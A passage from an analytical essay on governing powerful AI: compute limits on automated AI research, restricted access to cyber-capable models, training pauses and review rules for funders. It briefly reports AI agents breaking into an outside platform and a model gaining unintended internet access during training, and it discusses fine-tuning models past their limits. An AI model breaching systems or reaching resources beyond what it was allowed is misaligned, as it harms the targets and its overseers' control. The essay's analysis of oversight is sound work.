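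Only a handful of companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could test each model at intervals during training, or work inside the company. MacAskill expects few violations, because companies could still make large profits from other kinds of AI, and violators could go to prison or lose the right to train models. He also thinks countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use many of its advanced capabilities.

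The incentives to cheat may be stronger than MacAskill expects. Companies sell coding tools, and a model that writes better software can also do more of the programming in AI research. A reader of the note commented that a bright line would be hard to draw around AI that can "meaningfully" do such research. MacAskill argues that the line needn't be exact, since fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. But fraud involves deception, while a company that improves its coding model can honestly say it did so for its customers. It might be easier to enforce a limit on a measured result, such as how much faster researchers finish a fixed set of tasks with the model's help, though such measurements are still weak.

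People can also modify a model after training it. A little further training, called fine-tuning, might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one while using far less computing power than the limit allows. Developers can watch for this if the model stays on their servers, but not if they publish its weights.

A fixed limit would also become less effective each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, a model that takes the full limit to train today will take a ninth as much compute in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would give them more companies to inspect.

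MacAskill concedes that covering every dangerous capability and preventing modification may be too difficult. He calls the note a work in progress and has no current plans to develop it. Its central idea still seems better than banning all large training runs, provided someone can write a definition of automated AI research that inspectors can test.

### Giving defenders a head start

*Differential access* means giving a capability to some users earlier or more fully than to others. It suits capabilities that help or harm depending on who uses them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried it with their strongest models for cybersecurity.

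Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. In April it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits, after which users would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries would join, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first.

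Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes:

| Level | What users may do | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Respond to attacks, analyze malicious software | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
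| Red Team | Also carry out authorized test attacks | Organizations only |
| Specialized | Test safety-critical systems such as power grids, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

The price has fallen by more than two-thirds. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Everyone else can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

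OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but at first gave only a small group of "alpha testers" access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's program for trusted security users, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, the defensive part of that program. Its terms for trusted users prohibit stealing data, creating malicious software and testing systems without authorization. In November, OpenAI released a specialized model called GPT-6 Cyber, starting with some customers of Daybreak Red, which covers offensive testing.

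### What the restricted releases achieved

The companies' own figures are impressive. CNA reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarizes other outlets' reports. OpenAI also used it to prepare patches for 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers. That search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per possible flaw.

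These are mostly counts of flaws found, and a head start protects people only if defenders use it to make repairs. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counts only 15 more repairs in Anthropic's ledger in November than in September, while Anthropic's dashboard shows an increase of 208 over about the same period. VulnCheck also reports that the developers of curl, a common program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

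VulnCheck's criticism is fair about open-source software but doesn't settle whether the program as a whole worked. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, and these repairs never appear in the public ledger. Outsiders can therefore check only the open-source repairs, which are probably slower than the partners' own.

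The benefit also depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. AISI's figures suggest a shorter time, since open-weight models have recently been 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The table applies that gap to Mythos Preview, counting from April 7.

| Who got access | Date | Head start left with a 4-month gap | Head start left with a 7-month gap |
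|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial organizations | April 7 | 4 months | 7 months |
| About 150 more | June 2 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Security teams that apply | October 6 | None | 1 month |

The real gap may be longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of earlier models. Vetted users also receive newer models as they appear, which renews their advantage. Even so, the organizations that joined in June, some of which supply power and water, may have lost a quarter to half of the first head start before they could begin. A developer planning a restricted release could reduce this loss by vetting such organizations before the model is ready.

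Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Their argument gets stronger as open models improve. While open models are much weaker, looser limits would give attackers new capabilities, but once open models catch up, the limits mostly slow down defenders.

Access can also end without warning. The US government once ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it for some American organizations. A hospital or water company that relies on a restricted model therefore needs a plan for working without it.

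### Is speeding up easier than slowing down?

Forethought generally prefers speeding up helpful applications to slowing down dangerous ones. Speeding up is more cooperative, because nearly everyone welcomes a beneficial tool, while delaying a technology means opposing people who want it. It is also easier, because one team can build a tool without asking anyone, but if one company gives up a profitable invention, another may develop it.

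The pauses of 2026 are a partial counterexample. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the growing risks to its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration mistake. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

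Neither company needed a consensus to pause. But both were delaying their own models after alarming incidents, and the pauses were short. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is 5 to 9 percent of a lead of 4 to 7 months, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a delay long enough for competitors to catch up.

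OpenAI also used the September pause to speed up its defenses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had AI agents attack its own research systems, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network and resumed training with no internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities. Their findings are a good reason not to let a company decide by itself when a pause can end.

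A long slowdown would require much more cooperation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide effort to coordinate the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies were willing to take this step on their own, but coordinating the pace requires competitors to agree, as Forethought's argument would predict.

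Speeding up isn't always cooperative either. For example, the open-source maintainers asked for reports to come more slowly. Forethought's advice is still sound for most funders, because they have no training runs to pause. AI developers can both speed up capabilities and pause training, and a pause is most useful when they have specific repairs to make before they continue.

### The unilateralist's curse

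The freedom to speed up a capability without asking anyone also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose five funders independently consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 20 percent chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten funders, that chance rises to 89 percent. The most optimistic funder decides for everyone, even if all of them are careful and mean well. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

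Funders can reduce the problem by agreeing not to act alone. In the table, each funder is assumed to have the same 80 percent chance of recognizing and approving a helpful project.

| Funders who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Helpful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | More than 99.9% |
| At least two | 26% | 99% |
| At least three | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

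Requiring a second approval removes more than half of the risk and blocks almost no helpful projects. Requiring every funder to approve would block two-thirds of the helpful projects, so it is a poor solution unless a catastrophe is possible. As with outside assessors, extra approvals help only if the funders judge independently.

The curse is weaker when a capability is clearly protective. If each of five funders had only a 1 percent chance of misjudging a project, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least one would wrongly approve it. A funder who wants to speed up an outbreak detector can reasonably go ahead alone. One considering the unrest forecaster should first ask other funders whether they turned it down and why, because a capability that looks neglected may be one that several careful people have already rejected.

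### Reviewing the decision

A good decision can become a bad one as the capability improves. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.6 every three months, so an annual review would come much too late. Reviews can be less frequent for capabilities that change more slowly.

Suppose a funder pays for an AI tool that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software, and that only vetted hospitals can use it. Its review plan might look like this:

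| What to measure | How often | What result should change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, and repairs that hospitals have installed | Monthly | If the number of open flaws rises three months in a row, stop looking for new ones and pay for repairs |
| Repair times at small clinics and large hospitals | Every three months | If clinics fall further behind, delay any wider release until they have help |
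| Similar tools from other suppliers | Every three months | If hospitals can buy an equally good tool, end the subsidy |
| Benefit of the project's methods to general AI developers | Before each publication | If it would speed them up noticeably, keep the method private |
| Attacks that used the tool | Continuously | After one confirmed serious attack, suspend access and investigate |
| Open-weight models' results on the same tasks | After each major release | If they match the tool, drop limits that mainly slow down defenders |

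The funder should choose these results before the project starts, before anyone's reputation depends on its success. Project Glasswing shows why. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, which is better than most companies do. It also said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them. Yet the number of flaws it had reported that had no known fix roughly tripled between late May and November. Under the first rule in the table, Anthropic would probably have paused its search. Critics and supporters also disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed, so the funder should define in advance what counts as a fix, preferably one that users have installed.

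Too many stopping rules can end a good project by accident. If a funder checks six measures four times a year, and each measure has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 71 percent. If the funder stops only when the same measure raises an alarm at two checks in a row, the chance of stopping by mistake falls to about 4 percent. Waiting for a second alarm is sensible for repair times or competing products, but a confirmed attack on a hospital should suspend access immediately.

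The reviewers should be people whose income doesn't depend on the project, and they need the power to stop payments or access. Nobody can recall weights or methods once they are published, so the funder should require a separate review before publication, with stricter standards than for reversible steps.
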